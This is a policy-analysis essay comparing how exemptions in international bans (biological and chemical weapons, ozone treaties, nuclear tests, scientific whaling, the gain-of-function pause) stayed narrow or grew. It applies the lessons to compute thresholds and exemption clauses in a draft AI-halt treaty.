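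In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme Russia had inherited, banned offensive work by decree and agreed with the United States and Britain on further visits. That process had collapsed by 1996, partly because the three governments couldn't agree on visits to military sites, and it had not established whether Russia was complying. Many of the officers who had run the weapons programme went on to control Russia's biodefence programme and the commission overseeing disarmament.

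A cap on quantities probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, because leaders who were willing to break the treaty in secret would have broken the cap too. Banning all work on dangerous germs would have made the laboratories harder to explain, but it would also have ended much vaccine research. Regular inspections had a better chance, because producing germs by the ton requires large plants. But the visits of the early 1990s show that a host government can still deny a great deal when inspectors see only the sites it agrees to open.

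South Africa also broke the convention, on a much smaller scale. It joined in 1975 and from 1981 to 1993 ran Project Coast, which supplied biological agents to covert units for assassinations. Cross and Klotz note that diplomats dealt with both the Soviet and South African cases outside the convention's own procedures, possibly because those procedures would have required sharing secret intelligence with too many governments.

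### The secret American projects

On 4 September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret US projects that officials described as defensive. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without dangerous germs inside. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced only harmless microbes. In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

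The first part of Article I allows dangerous germs for protective work, and government officials argued that the treaty also allowed research on munitions if the aim was defence. Nobody intended to use the copied bomb, so in their view it wasn't "designed" for hostile purposes, even though the Soviet original was.

Critics replied that the word "protective" appears only in the first part of Article I. The second part bans weapons and means of delivery without mentioning protection, and they argued that a copy of a germ bomb still has a hostile design, whoever makes it. Some officials in the Clinton administration, under which the work began, had also worried that the work violated the treaty. The critics seem to have the better argument about the bomb, though it isn't conclusive because it depends on what "designed" means. Their case against the other two projects is weaker because those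 fall mainly under the first part, where small quantities and a real defensive purpose are a good answer.

The legal argument was harder to settle because the United States had not mentioned the projects in the yearly reports that treaty members exchange. If Russia had secretly copied an American germ bomb and left it out of its reports, Washington would hardly have accepted that the work was defensive. The New York Times also reported that the Bush administration had just rejected a plan for checking compliance with the treaty, in significant part because it wanted to keep such projects secret.

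#### Growth after 2001

Within weeks of the report, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died before any trial, and the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. Cross and Klotz accept that a biodefence scientist was responsible but treat the attack as an aberration. They may be right that another is unlikely, but if the FBI was correct, lawful defence research supplied the material and the skill for the deadliest germ attack in modern American history.

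The US responded by greatly expanding its biodefence work. Ari Schuler, an analyst at the Center for Biosecurity, an American research group, put federal spending on civilian biodefence at $414 million in the 2001 financial year and proposed spending for 2005 at $7.6 billion, about 18 times as much. This increase overstates the growth in risky research because the totals include buying medicines and preparing hospitals. But the government also paid for new high-security laboratories and a new threat assessment centre.

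In a 2004 article called *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, Milton Leitenberg, Richard Spertzel and James Leonard warned that the research planned for that centre could amount to developing weapons, or look like it to everyone else. Leonard had negotiated the convention for the United States. The government replied that the work was defensive and that its own reviewers checked it against the treaty. Those reviewers may well have been careful, but other governments could not verify their conclusions.

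It's difficult to say how far the exemption crept, because nobody had ever set the amount of defence research it allowed. An 18-fold increase in spending exceeded no limit and needed no other country's approval. Nor is there public evidence that the United States rebuilt a germ arsenal. More Americans did learn to handle dangerous germs, which would make an arsenal easier to rebuild, so the ban may have lost some of its force without anyone intending it. (Washington's later pause on funding some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, came mostly from fear of accidents.)

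### Yearly reports

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion. One of the forms covers biodefence programmes, so if every member submitted complete and honest reports, governments could learn a good deal about how others use the exemption.

Participation has improved but is still poor. Members filed 106 reports in 2023, according to CBW Events (2025), and a record 113 in 2024. With 189 members today, that record is about 60 percent. Daniel Feakes, head of the small UN unit that supports the convention, gave more detail in August 2025, as a transcript of United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) shows:

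| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports received by mid-August 2025 | 102 |
| Reports received by the April 2025 deadline | 67 |
| Members that reported in each of the last six years | 63 |
| Members that had never reported | 35, down from 62 in 2020 |
| Reports in 2025 that only other governments could read | 65% |

Countries may file reports that no one studies. At a 2024 workshop, about 60 of the officials responsible for national reports answered a survey. Only 7 percent regularly read other countries' reports, while 59 percent rarely or never looked at them. In many countries, these officials also lack the legal power to demand information from other ministries or laboratories.

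In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also question whether the reports are complete and accurate. Feakes told the meeting that the reports were never meant for assessing compliance. An honest government can use them to explain an unusual laboratory before anybody asks, but nothing in the forms prevents a dishonest one from completing them all and leaving out the work that matters. The American omissions suggest that even a government that believes its work is lawful may do this.

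### The protocol that failed in 2001

During the 1990s the members negotiated an addition to the treaty, called a protocol, that would have introduced on-site checks. Under the final draft, a government could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, and visitors would also have gone to randomly selected sites. Cross and Klotz point out that the draft never used the word "verification". Its negotiators had accepted that visitors couldn't prove what biological research was for, so they aimed for transparency.

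In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat but would expose American defence secrets and commercial information. The Soviet case gives the first objection some support, since Soviet officials had denied to visitors that they had a huge programme. But a check that can't prove innocence may still make cheating harder and riskier, because moving or disguising a production line before each visit takes a lot of work, and people who help may later defect.

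Several other governments wanted to continue without the United States, but their own rules required consensus, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) recalls. President Obama later declined to revive the protocol. Cross and Klotz regret its loss, but they think the convention has worked tolerably well without it, chiefly because most governments see little military use for germ weapons. If they are right, the small number of known violations is only weak evidence that the purpose rule works, because governments seldom stretch an exemption to get something they don't want.

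### The talks up to 2026

The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By December 2025 the group had agreed on only about half of its draft report. The annual meeting that followed was scheduled for three days but adopted its final report on the first. It adopted neither a programme of work nor rules of procedure, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Russia had been objecting for years to the rules on observers. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events (2025) reported.

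In February 2026 the United States proposed that discussions of verification concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require governments to destroy existing ones. Many governments wanted a broader scope, and some wanted it to include the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation because they think export controls unfairly deny them equipment. So the purpose exemption is also part of a trade dispute. Governments that export biological equipment want to decide for themselves whether a buyer's purpose is peaceful, and importers want a way to challenge a refusal.

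The talks made progress in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members had provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of the text by the end of that session, but any government can still reject the whole package. Even a deal would not bring inspectors, since members broadly agree only to create another working group to study verification. The current group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

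### Accusations that nobody can settle

Russia had complained for years about American funding for biological laboratories in former Soviet countries. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that laboratories there were part of a joint weapons programme with the United States, and offered documents that its forces had collected in occupied territory. Ukraine and the United States answered that their cooperation was peaceful, and the United States said that much of it was the kind of assistance that Article X of the convention encourages.

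Russia first called a consultation under Article V. The meeting ended without consensus, although a large majority of the participating governments rejected the accusations. In October Russia filed the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's history. It proposed that the 15 members of the Security Council form a commission to investigate and report by 30 November, about five weeks later. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

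The published evidence for the Russian claim was weak. The UN disarmament office said repeatedly that it knew of no such weapons programme, and Russia brought the Security Council much the same material that had failed to convince the Article V meeting. But Russia rightly said that the UN office was relying on Ukraine's yearly reports and had no means of checking them. This didn't make the accusation more likely to be true, but it meant the office could say only that it was unaware of a programme. An inspectorate with access might have been able to say that it had looked and found nothing.

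American suspicions about Russia have a stronger historical basis. The Soviet programme was real, and outsiders never got full access to its military sites. In 2020 the US State Department listed Russia among four countries that raised compliance concerns, but said only North Korea had an offensive programme. By 2023 it was alleging that Russia had one too. The Washington Post later published satellite images of major building work at Sergiev Posad-6, a military site near Moscow where Soviet scientists once worked on weapons. The images were consistent with a new high-security laboratory, according to NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency*.

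The site's commander called it the backbone of Russia's biological defence. Russia had also said it had nothing new to declare, which is hard to reconcile with so much construction. That is a good reason to distrust its reports, but satellite images can't show what a laboratory is for. NTI acknowledges that a laboratory for studying a deadly germ may look identical to one for turning it into a weapon. The State Department may have better secret evidence, but other governments can't examine it.

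Russia and the United States have each accused the other of hiding weapons work behind an exemption for peaceful research. The evidence for one accusation is much stronger than for the other, but the convention's procedures haven't settled either. The only earlier Article V meeting, over Cuba's 1997 claim that the United States had spread crop-eating insects on the island, also reached no conclusion.

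### The chemical treaty's one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to address a similar problem, because armies want small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. The treaty also uses a general purpose criterion, but adds much stricter rules for the chemicals on its Schedule 1, which lists the most dangerous ones with little or no peaceful use.

| | Germs and toxins under the biological treaty | Schedule 1 chemicals |
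|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective |
| Quantity | Whatever the purpose justifies | At most one tonne per country at any time |
| Places | No limit | One main small-scale facility, with a few exceptions |
| Reporting | Yearly reports that many members don't file | Compulsory declarations, including plans for the next year |
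| Inspection | None | Regular visits by international inspectors |

The treaty also limits these exceptions. A country may use a second site for protective work, but it can make no more than 10 kilograms a year there. Small laboratories can make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, but not for protective purposes. The treaty also limits the size of the vessels at the main facility, so that a government can't build a large plant and promise to keep its output low.

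This exemption has worked well. Fewer than 30 Schedule 1 facilities exist worldwide, and before the pandemic they received about 11 inspections a year in total. No government is publicly known to have turned a declared protective laboratory into a source of chemical weapons. Even if all 193 members held the full tonne each is allowed, they would have about 0.3 percent of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that governments declared for destruction.

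Governments have still broken the Chemical Weapons Convention in other ways. International investigators found that Syria's forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 attack in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents. Members didn't add the Novichoks to Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, until 2019. Using any poison as a weapon was already illegal, but the delay shows that a list can omit dangerous chemicals for years. The one-tonne cap on each member's Schedule 1 chemicals prevents a military stockpile, but a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, and the cap can't prevent every small attack.

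The chemical treaty also exempts law enforcement, on looser terms and with no tonnage limit. It allows police to use tear gas, but some governments explored stronger chemicals that make people unconscious. In 2002 Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Members argued about such chemicals for years before deciding in 2021 that using them as aerosols for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty. The protective exemption caused far less trouble under the same treaty and with the same inspectors, which suggests its narrow terms helped.

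However, the one-tonne rule wouldn't work in the biological treaty. Making more nerve agent takes ingredients and a suitable plant, but bacteria multiply by themselves. A culture that doubles 20 times grows about a million-fold, so a government could keep a tiny, lawful sample for years and grow a large amount shortly before it wanted a weapon. A useful cap would have to cover production equipment rather than germs, but vaccine and food companies own similar equipment. Inspectors would then have to judge purpose again, in far more buildings than the chemical inspectors visit for Schedule 1.

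## What separates exemptions that stayed narrow from those that grew?

Exemptions stayed narrow when somebody other than the user capped the total and outsiders could check it. Three of the eight exemptions covered so far worked this way, and they either shrank or stayed small. They were for asthma inhalers, critical uses of methyl bromide, and chemical defence. The other five had no cap on the total, and none shrank as a result of its own rules. But a cap is a poor guide to whether an exemption undermines a ban, which depends mostly on what people release or learn while doing the permitted work.

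### Eight exemptions compared

| Exemption | Cap on total | Expiry date | Who decides | Easy to tell from banned work? | Substitute arrived? | Gives the forbidden harm or capability? | Quantity; purposes; duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhalers | Yes, yearly | Yes | Treaty members | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by the tonne | Fell to zero; narrowed; ended about 2015 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Yes, yearly | Yes | Treaty members, partly on the applicant's own findings | Partly | Yes, crop by crop | Yes, by the tonne | 16,050 tonnes fell to under 3; narrowed; apparently over after 20 years |
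| Quarantine fumigation | No | No | Each government | No | For some goods | Yes, by the tonne | No limit; same purposes; continues |
| Feedstock | No | No | Companies | No | Seldom | Through leaks and by-products | No limit; any product; continues |
| Civil nuclear explosions | On size, not number | No | Each government | No | For some uses | Yes, for a new nuclear power | About 150 explosions; Soviet purposes rose from 2 to about 13; last in 1988 |
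| Subcritical tests | No | No | Each government | No | No | Partly | No clear rise in number; broad; continues |
| Biological defence | No | No | Each government | No | No | Much of it | US spending rose about 18-fold; broadened; continues |
| Chemical defence | Yes, one tonne per country | No | Treaty sets limits, inspectors check | Yes, at declared sites | No | Little | Stayed small; same purposes; continues |

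Several of these entries are debatable. The "mostly" for CFCs describes the paperwork, because a CFC molecule meant for an inhaler is identical to one meant for a refrigerator. A few companies each had permission for a stated tonnage, which made diversion easier to notice.

The methyl bromide exemption looks narrow only because we know how it ended. A table compiled in 2005, when the American exemption was at its largest, would have listed it among the failures. The exemptions for chemical defence and subcritical tests are still in use, so their entries could change too.

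The exemptions for quarantine fumigation and feedstock have no limit, but that alone doesn't mean they grew. Quarantine now accounts for almost all lawful fumigation with methyl bromide, largely because farmers stopped using the gas. The biodefence figure is also rough, because it includes much more than germ research.

The exemption for civil nuclear explosions is the hardest to classify, because the superpowers learned little from them but India gained a working nuclear device. The exemption also ended for reasons other than its own rules.

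Using the column on forbidden harm or capability to explain hollowing out would be circular. The column describes a feature of the exempt work, but it is also the fourth measure of the outcome, the one that shows hollowing out. The other columns can at least be tested as explanations of why an exemption grew.

### Caps, and who sets them

The best evidence comes from comparing similar exemptions. Farmers and ports both had exemptions to use methyl bromide, but only the farm exemption had a yearly cap, and it was the one that closed. The exemptions for chemical and biological defence serve much the same purpose, but the biological one, which has no cap or inspectors, has caused far more suspicion.

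Capped exemptions didn't grow, even though governments could have raised the caps. The members of the Montreal Protocol could have done so at any annual meeting, and in 2005 they set a very generous cap for American farmers. But they had to choose the number again each year, in public, after experts had commented on it. The one-tonne limit on nerve agents and similar chemicals is written into the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a government that wanted more would have to persuade the others to change the treaty.

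An expiry date seems to matter less than a cap. The exemption for chemical defence has no expiry date and has stayed small for nearly 30 years. For inhalers, the expiry date mattered mainly because it made users keep reapplying.

Hollowing out, by contrast, depended less on the number of permitted acts in the case of nuclear testing than on how much they differed from the forbidden one. Neither subcritical tests nor civil nuclear explosions had a cap on their number. But a subcritical test stops short of the chain reaction that a designer most needs to see, while a civil explosion is a full nuclear explosion, so even one a year would have undermined the 1996 treaty.

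### Rival explanations

Governments may accept strict limits only where they have little use for more, in which case the limits would look effective even if they changed nothing. Armies need very little nerve agent for defensive work, so a one-tonne limit barely constrained them. The United States wanted thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide, and it got an exemption with a looser test.

This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for inhalers very well, because the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened the inhaler rules four times while companies were still applying for CFCs. It also doesn't explain why one gas had a cap for farms and none for ports, unless ports needed it much more. Perhaps they did in 1992, but the list of alternatives has grown since then and the rule hasn't changed.

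Another possible explanation is that some exemptions closed because substitutes became available. Inhaler companies found new propellants and growers found other ways to kill pests, so nobody needed the exemptions any more. A substitute was probably necessary in both cases. But the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide remains open, even though heat, phosphine and other treatments can replace it for some traded goods. The chemical defence exemption has stayed narrow without any substitute. So a substitute seems to determine whether an exemption can end, and a cap limits the damage it does until then.

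Whether an exemption stays narrow also depends partly on who benefits from it. By the 1990s no industry was defending civil nuclear explosions. American strawberry growers had their government's support and won years of delay. Inhaler companies had less reason to resist, because they could sell the replacement. Weapons laboratories are in a stronger position than any of these groups, because the government that grants their permission also wants the results.

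How much of a banned substance the beneficiaries want matters more than how weak they are. Armies aren't weak, yet their chemical exemption stayed small, because an army that needs a few kilograms of nerve agent has no reason to fight for ten tonnes. A grower who loses sales for every untreated field, by contrast, will keep asking for more gas.

These explanations work best together. How much the beneficiaries want determines how hard they push, a cap set by others limits what they get, and a substitute lets them stop pushing. Eight cases are too few to tell reliably how much each factor contributed.

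### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

None of this explains why governments could write a checkable cap for nerve agents but not for germs. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes that whether governments can agree to limit a technology with both military and civilian uses depends on two features of the technology.

The first factor is distinguishability, or how easily military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the two look alike, whether people develop them in the same way and use them in similar places, and how fast one can become the other. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, governments need inspections or very good intelligence to catch a violation.

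The other feature is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection reveals beyond what the inspectors came to check. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn about little besides nuclear work. But inspectors checking civilian drone factories for armed drones could also learn trade secrets and find weaknesses in the country's other military drones.

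| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects; governments can often rely on their own intelligence | Inspections needed, and governments can usually tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Inspections risky, but seldom needed | "Dead zone": inspections needed, but too risky to accept |

Rockets show how a technology can move between these categories. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Within a few years both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. American officials could then tell the two apart from a distance, so they stopped demanding inspections and agreed to limits with the Soviet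 Union in the 1970s.

Military and civilian uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate over time. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and the 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration argued that it couldn't verify a full ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

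Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 episodes. They coded 23 as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That is impressive, but they scored both the technologies and how well each episode fit the theory themselves.

Their theory is about whether governments can agree on limits, so using it to explain exemptions goes beyond its original purpose. Inhalers fit it reasonably well, since the exempt work had few users and was fairly easy to trace. Feedstock and quarantine fumigation also fit, since they are hard to separate from banned uses and are spread across factories and ports worldwide. Civil nuclear explosions fit too. They were hard to tell from weapon tests but had few users, and in 1976 the superpowers accepted observers with instruments for the largest projects. Biological defence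 is in the dead zone and, as the theory predicts, the treaty has no inspectors.

Subcritical tests fit the theory less well. Under the theory, governments should find inspections tolerable because nuclear technology has few uses, yet no foreign observers attend these tests. The theory applies best to civilian reactors, because at a weapons laboratory an inspector needs to enter the room containing the secret that the government most wants to protect.

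Chemical and biological technology are a bigger problem for Vaynman and Volpe's explanation. They code the two identically from 1953 onward, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, little military integration and a great deal of civilian integration. But they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in the group where inspections can work. They justify the chemical placement by the weapons' narrow military role, but by their own coding, germ weapons have an equally narrow one. So distinguishability and integration can't explain why the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty didn't. The better explanation is probably that bacteria, unlike nerve agent, multiply by themselves.

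The one-tonne rule also suggests that the wording of an exemption partly determines how easy it is to tell permitted work from banned work. Negotiators confined most of the permitted work to one small, declared facility, so a large quantity of nerve agent anywhere else is suspicious, whatever its owner says it is for.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone. They think military AI will look like civilian AI, so telling them apart will require access to the systems' inner workings, and governments will refuse that access because the same technology will be everywhere. They suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, and accept that this would catch violations only after the damage was done.

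### Scientific whaling

A pattern drawn from eight cases is bound to fit those eight, so it needs testing on others. Scientific whaling is a good test because governments set their own caps. The international whaling convention of 1946 lets any member issue its nationals with permits to kill whales for research. *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a judgment of the International Court of Justice, reproduces the key clause, Article VIII, which lets each government set whatever limits on number it "thinks fit". Governments must send permits to a committee of scientists for comment, but the committee can't block them. The convention also requires the permit holder to process the whales as far as practicable, which in Japan meant selling the meat.

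If the pattern is right, this exemption should have grown wherever there was demand for whales. In 1982 the convention's members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, which would have exempted it, but according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, it withdrew the objection under American pressure. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began its Antarctic research programme the next season.

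The whaling commission publishes every reported catch since 1985. These are Japan's permit catches for selected years in the IWC's *Total Catches*, with each Antarctic season listed under the year it began:

| Year | Antarctic | North Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 | 0 | 273 |
| 1995 | 440 | 100 | 540 |
| 2005 | 866 | 377 | 1,243 |
| 2013 | 251 | 224 | 475 |
| 2014 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
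| 2018 | 334 | 306 | 640 |

The 2005 total was 45 percent of the 2,769 whales Japan caught commercially in 1986. The programme had also spread from Antarctic minke whales to the North Pacific and to fin, sei, Bryde's and sperm whales. Japan killed 17,637 whales under permits between 1987 and 2019, or about 530 a year. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, it had killed 840 this way in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. The yearly average therefore rose roughly twentyfold once commercial whaling was illegal.

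Other governments had the same right to issue permits but barely used it. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Norway and South Korea took fewer. Japan accounts for 95 percent of all whales killed under permits since the moratorium. The lax rule made this growth possible, but it happened because Japan's government had a fleet to maintain and a market for the meat.

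Japan argued in its defence that the moratorium rested on a lack of data, so collecting some made sense. It also pointed out that fisheries researchers often sell their catch to pay for their work. Australia quoted a Japanese official who in 1983 had described the goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context.

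Australia took the second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, to the International Court of Justice in 2010. The court ruled against Japan on 31 March 2014 by twelve votes to four. As the press release for the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) explains, the judges accepted that the programme broadly involved science. They held that this wasn't enough. The killing itself had to be "for purposes of" research, and a government's own opinion couldn't settle that. The judges therefore asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims, and found several reasons to doubt it:

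- Japan had no studies of whether it could use non-lethal methods or kill fewer whales.
- JARPA II had much the same subjects and methods as the earlier programme, yet it roughly doubled the planned catch of minke whales.
- Japan started it before the scientific committee had finished reviewing the earlier one.
- The plan called for 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a season. Over nine seasons the crews killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks.
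- The programme had no end date, had produced little science and cooperated little with other researchers.

The judges compared the size of the whale hunt with what the research required, so they didn't need to decide whether Japanese officials really wanted meat. This test is useful for any exemption that permits an activity for a particular purpose, because a court or inspector can apply it without establishing anyone's motives.

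The ruling, however, had a limited effect. The court told Japan to revoke the permits for JARPA II and issue no more for that programme. It declined to issue a general order against unscientific permits, since the convention already forbade them. Japan caught no Antarctic whales in 2014–15. It then issued new permits and caught 333 to 335 whales in each of the next four seasons, more than in any of the four seasons before the judgment. Outside review also came late, 27 years after the first programme began.

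In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and its total catch in 2020 was 307 whales, less than half the 2018 figure. Japan had killed more whales a year under an exemption from the moratorium than it did after it stopped claiming one. This fits the pattern well, though Japan's departure also shows that a government can leave an agreement when others try to restrict an exemption it values.

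### The gain-of-function pause

The other test is a halt on research within one country. On 17 October 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, the White House and the US health department announced a pause on certain gain-of-function experiments with influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The government would release no new money for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make these viruses more dangerous in mammals. Under the terms the department published, the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. Work under existing contracts stopped, but the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing grants.

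The pause on funding for gain-of-function research let some work continue in two ways. It did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make the virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for work "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to the NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, could therefore exempt projects it funded, with no limit on the number of exceptions and no fixed date for them to end.

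The exemption grew, as those terms would suggest. The pause on gain-of-function research cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the NIH had made exceptions for ten of them by the time the pause ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half the halted projects had therefore restarted before the government had a new policy.

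But this supports the pattern less than whaling does, because the pause probably covered too much to begin with. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) describes a meeting a few days after the announcement. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said her order to stop work included projects that monitored flu viruses already in circulation. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, called it potentially the worst possible time for a pause because people were still catching the disease. Researchers wanted to test treatments on a small animal that could catch MERS, but adapting the virus to such an animal could fall under the pause.

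Some of the ten exceptions may therefore have corrected a bad definition. If so, a high exemption rate is as much a sign of a badly defined halt as of lenient review. Counting projects can't show which it was, because one experiment that makes a flu virus airborne could matter more than the other 20 studies.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and HHS replaced it with a review of individual proposals (NIH 2017). Funding agencies had to send HHS any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic, and reviewers considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. This review resembled the inhaler test more than the old exception did. Its weakness was that the funding agency chose which projects to send, and the reviewers saw only a handful in the first few years.

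The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced that policy. He gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline. A pause that lasts until somebody writes a policy has no firm end date, so researchers with halted projects have a strong reason to seek exceptions instead of waiting.

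### How much these cases can prove

With only eight cases, a feature could match the three narrow exemptions by luck. If one feature picked out three of the eight at random, the chance of a match would be one in 56. The table has six features, and if each picked out three cases independently, the chance of at least one matching by luck would be about one in ten. Discretion over doubtful codings makes a lucky match even more likely.

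The cases aren't independent either. Half of them come from the Montreal Protocol, whose members based the methyl bromide test partly on the inhaler test they had written five years earlier. The features also tend to occur together. Exemptions with a yearly cap also had expert review, reporting and an expiry date, so we can't tell from the table whether a cap would work without them. The paired comparisons are more convincing because they hold the gas or the purpose constant, but ports and farms still differ in other ways, as do germs and nerve agents.

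The selection of cases is also biased toward famous ones. Historians and campaigners write about exemptions that caused a scandal or ended in triumph. An exemption that a few laboratories used quietly for 20 years gets hardly any attention, even if it is the most common kind. Whaling is among the most notorious exemptions in international law, so it was always likely to look bad. Checking the pattern against whaling can show whether it explains a known failure, but not whether it could have predicted one.

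The table's most serious omission is bans that failed because they had no exemption. Governments that couldn't get an exemption may have refused to sign, left early or never started negotiating, and lists of treaties seldom include such bans. Military powers might well have rejected the Biological Weapons Convention if it had outlawed vaccine work for soldiers. Because every exemption in the table belongs to a ban that enough governments accepted, the table can show which exemptions did less damage, but not whether those bans would have survived without them.

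## Which exemptions appear in AI halt proposals and in the 2026 pauses?

Proposals for an AI halt would mostly let people keep using existing models. The fullest draft treaty also lets a technical body permit new training runs of any size if it considers them safe. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, they kept some training going but stopped some testing and running of models, which the treaty would mostly not have restricted.

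### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. The drafters would prefer to limit what new models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP.

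| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, within those limits | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Keeping chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | No monitoring |

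The ban starts slightly below the best models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The separate limit on post-training covers any further training of a model built before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Governments can't stop people from using such models, but they can try to limit how much anyone improves them.

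To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer must hand over all the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the run's FLOP. The developer can use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full capacity, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. So the owner of an unmonitored cluster couldn't secretly train a large new model in any useful time, but could in principle exceed the post-training limit in a few months.

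### What Article IV(4) permits

Article IV(4) lets the technical body grant exemptions from these limits for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities deemed safe" by its head, the Director-General. An exemption can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it can create a presumption that the body will approve them.

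A hospital group that wanted to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that reads scans would need a judgment from the Director-General that the activity was safe, authorisation from the technical body, and no objection from Washington or Beijing. The ordinary rule for large runs seems to apply too, so inspectors from both countries would have to sign before training began.

This scrutiny is extensive, but all of it concerns safety. The hospital group wouldn't have to show that it needed the model or that a smaller one wouldn't be enough. The clause also doesn't limit the size or number of exempt runs, or set an end date for an exemption.

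The three named activities are only examples, since "such as" precedes them, and they describe uses rather than kinds of model. Article IV(4) doesn't require an exempt model to be narrow, so a hospital might seek an exemption for a general model that can read scans, talk to patients and write software. The drafters clearly have narrow models in mind, since they elsewhere describe the exemptions as being for "safe, application-specific AI activities". A Director-General who shared their view would presumably refuse the general model, but one who didn't could approve it.

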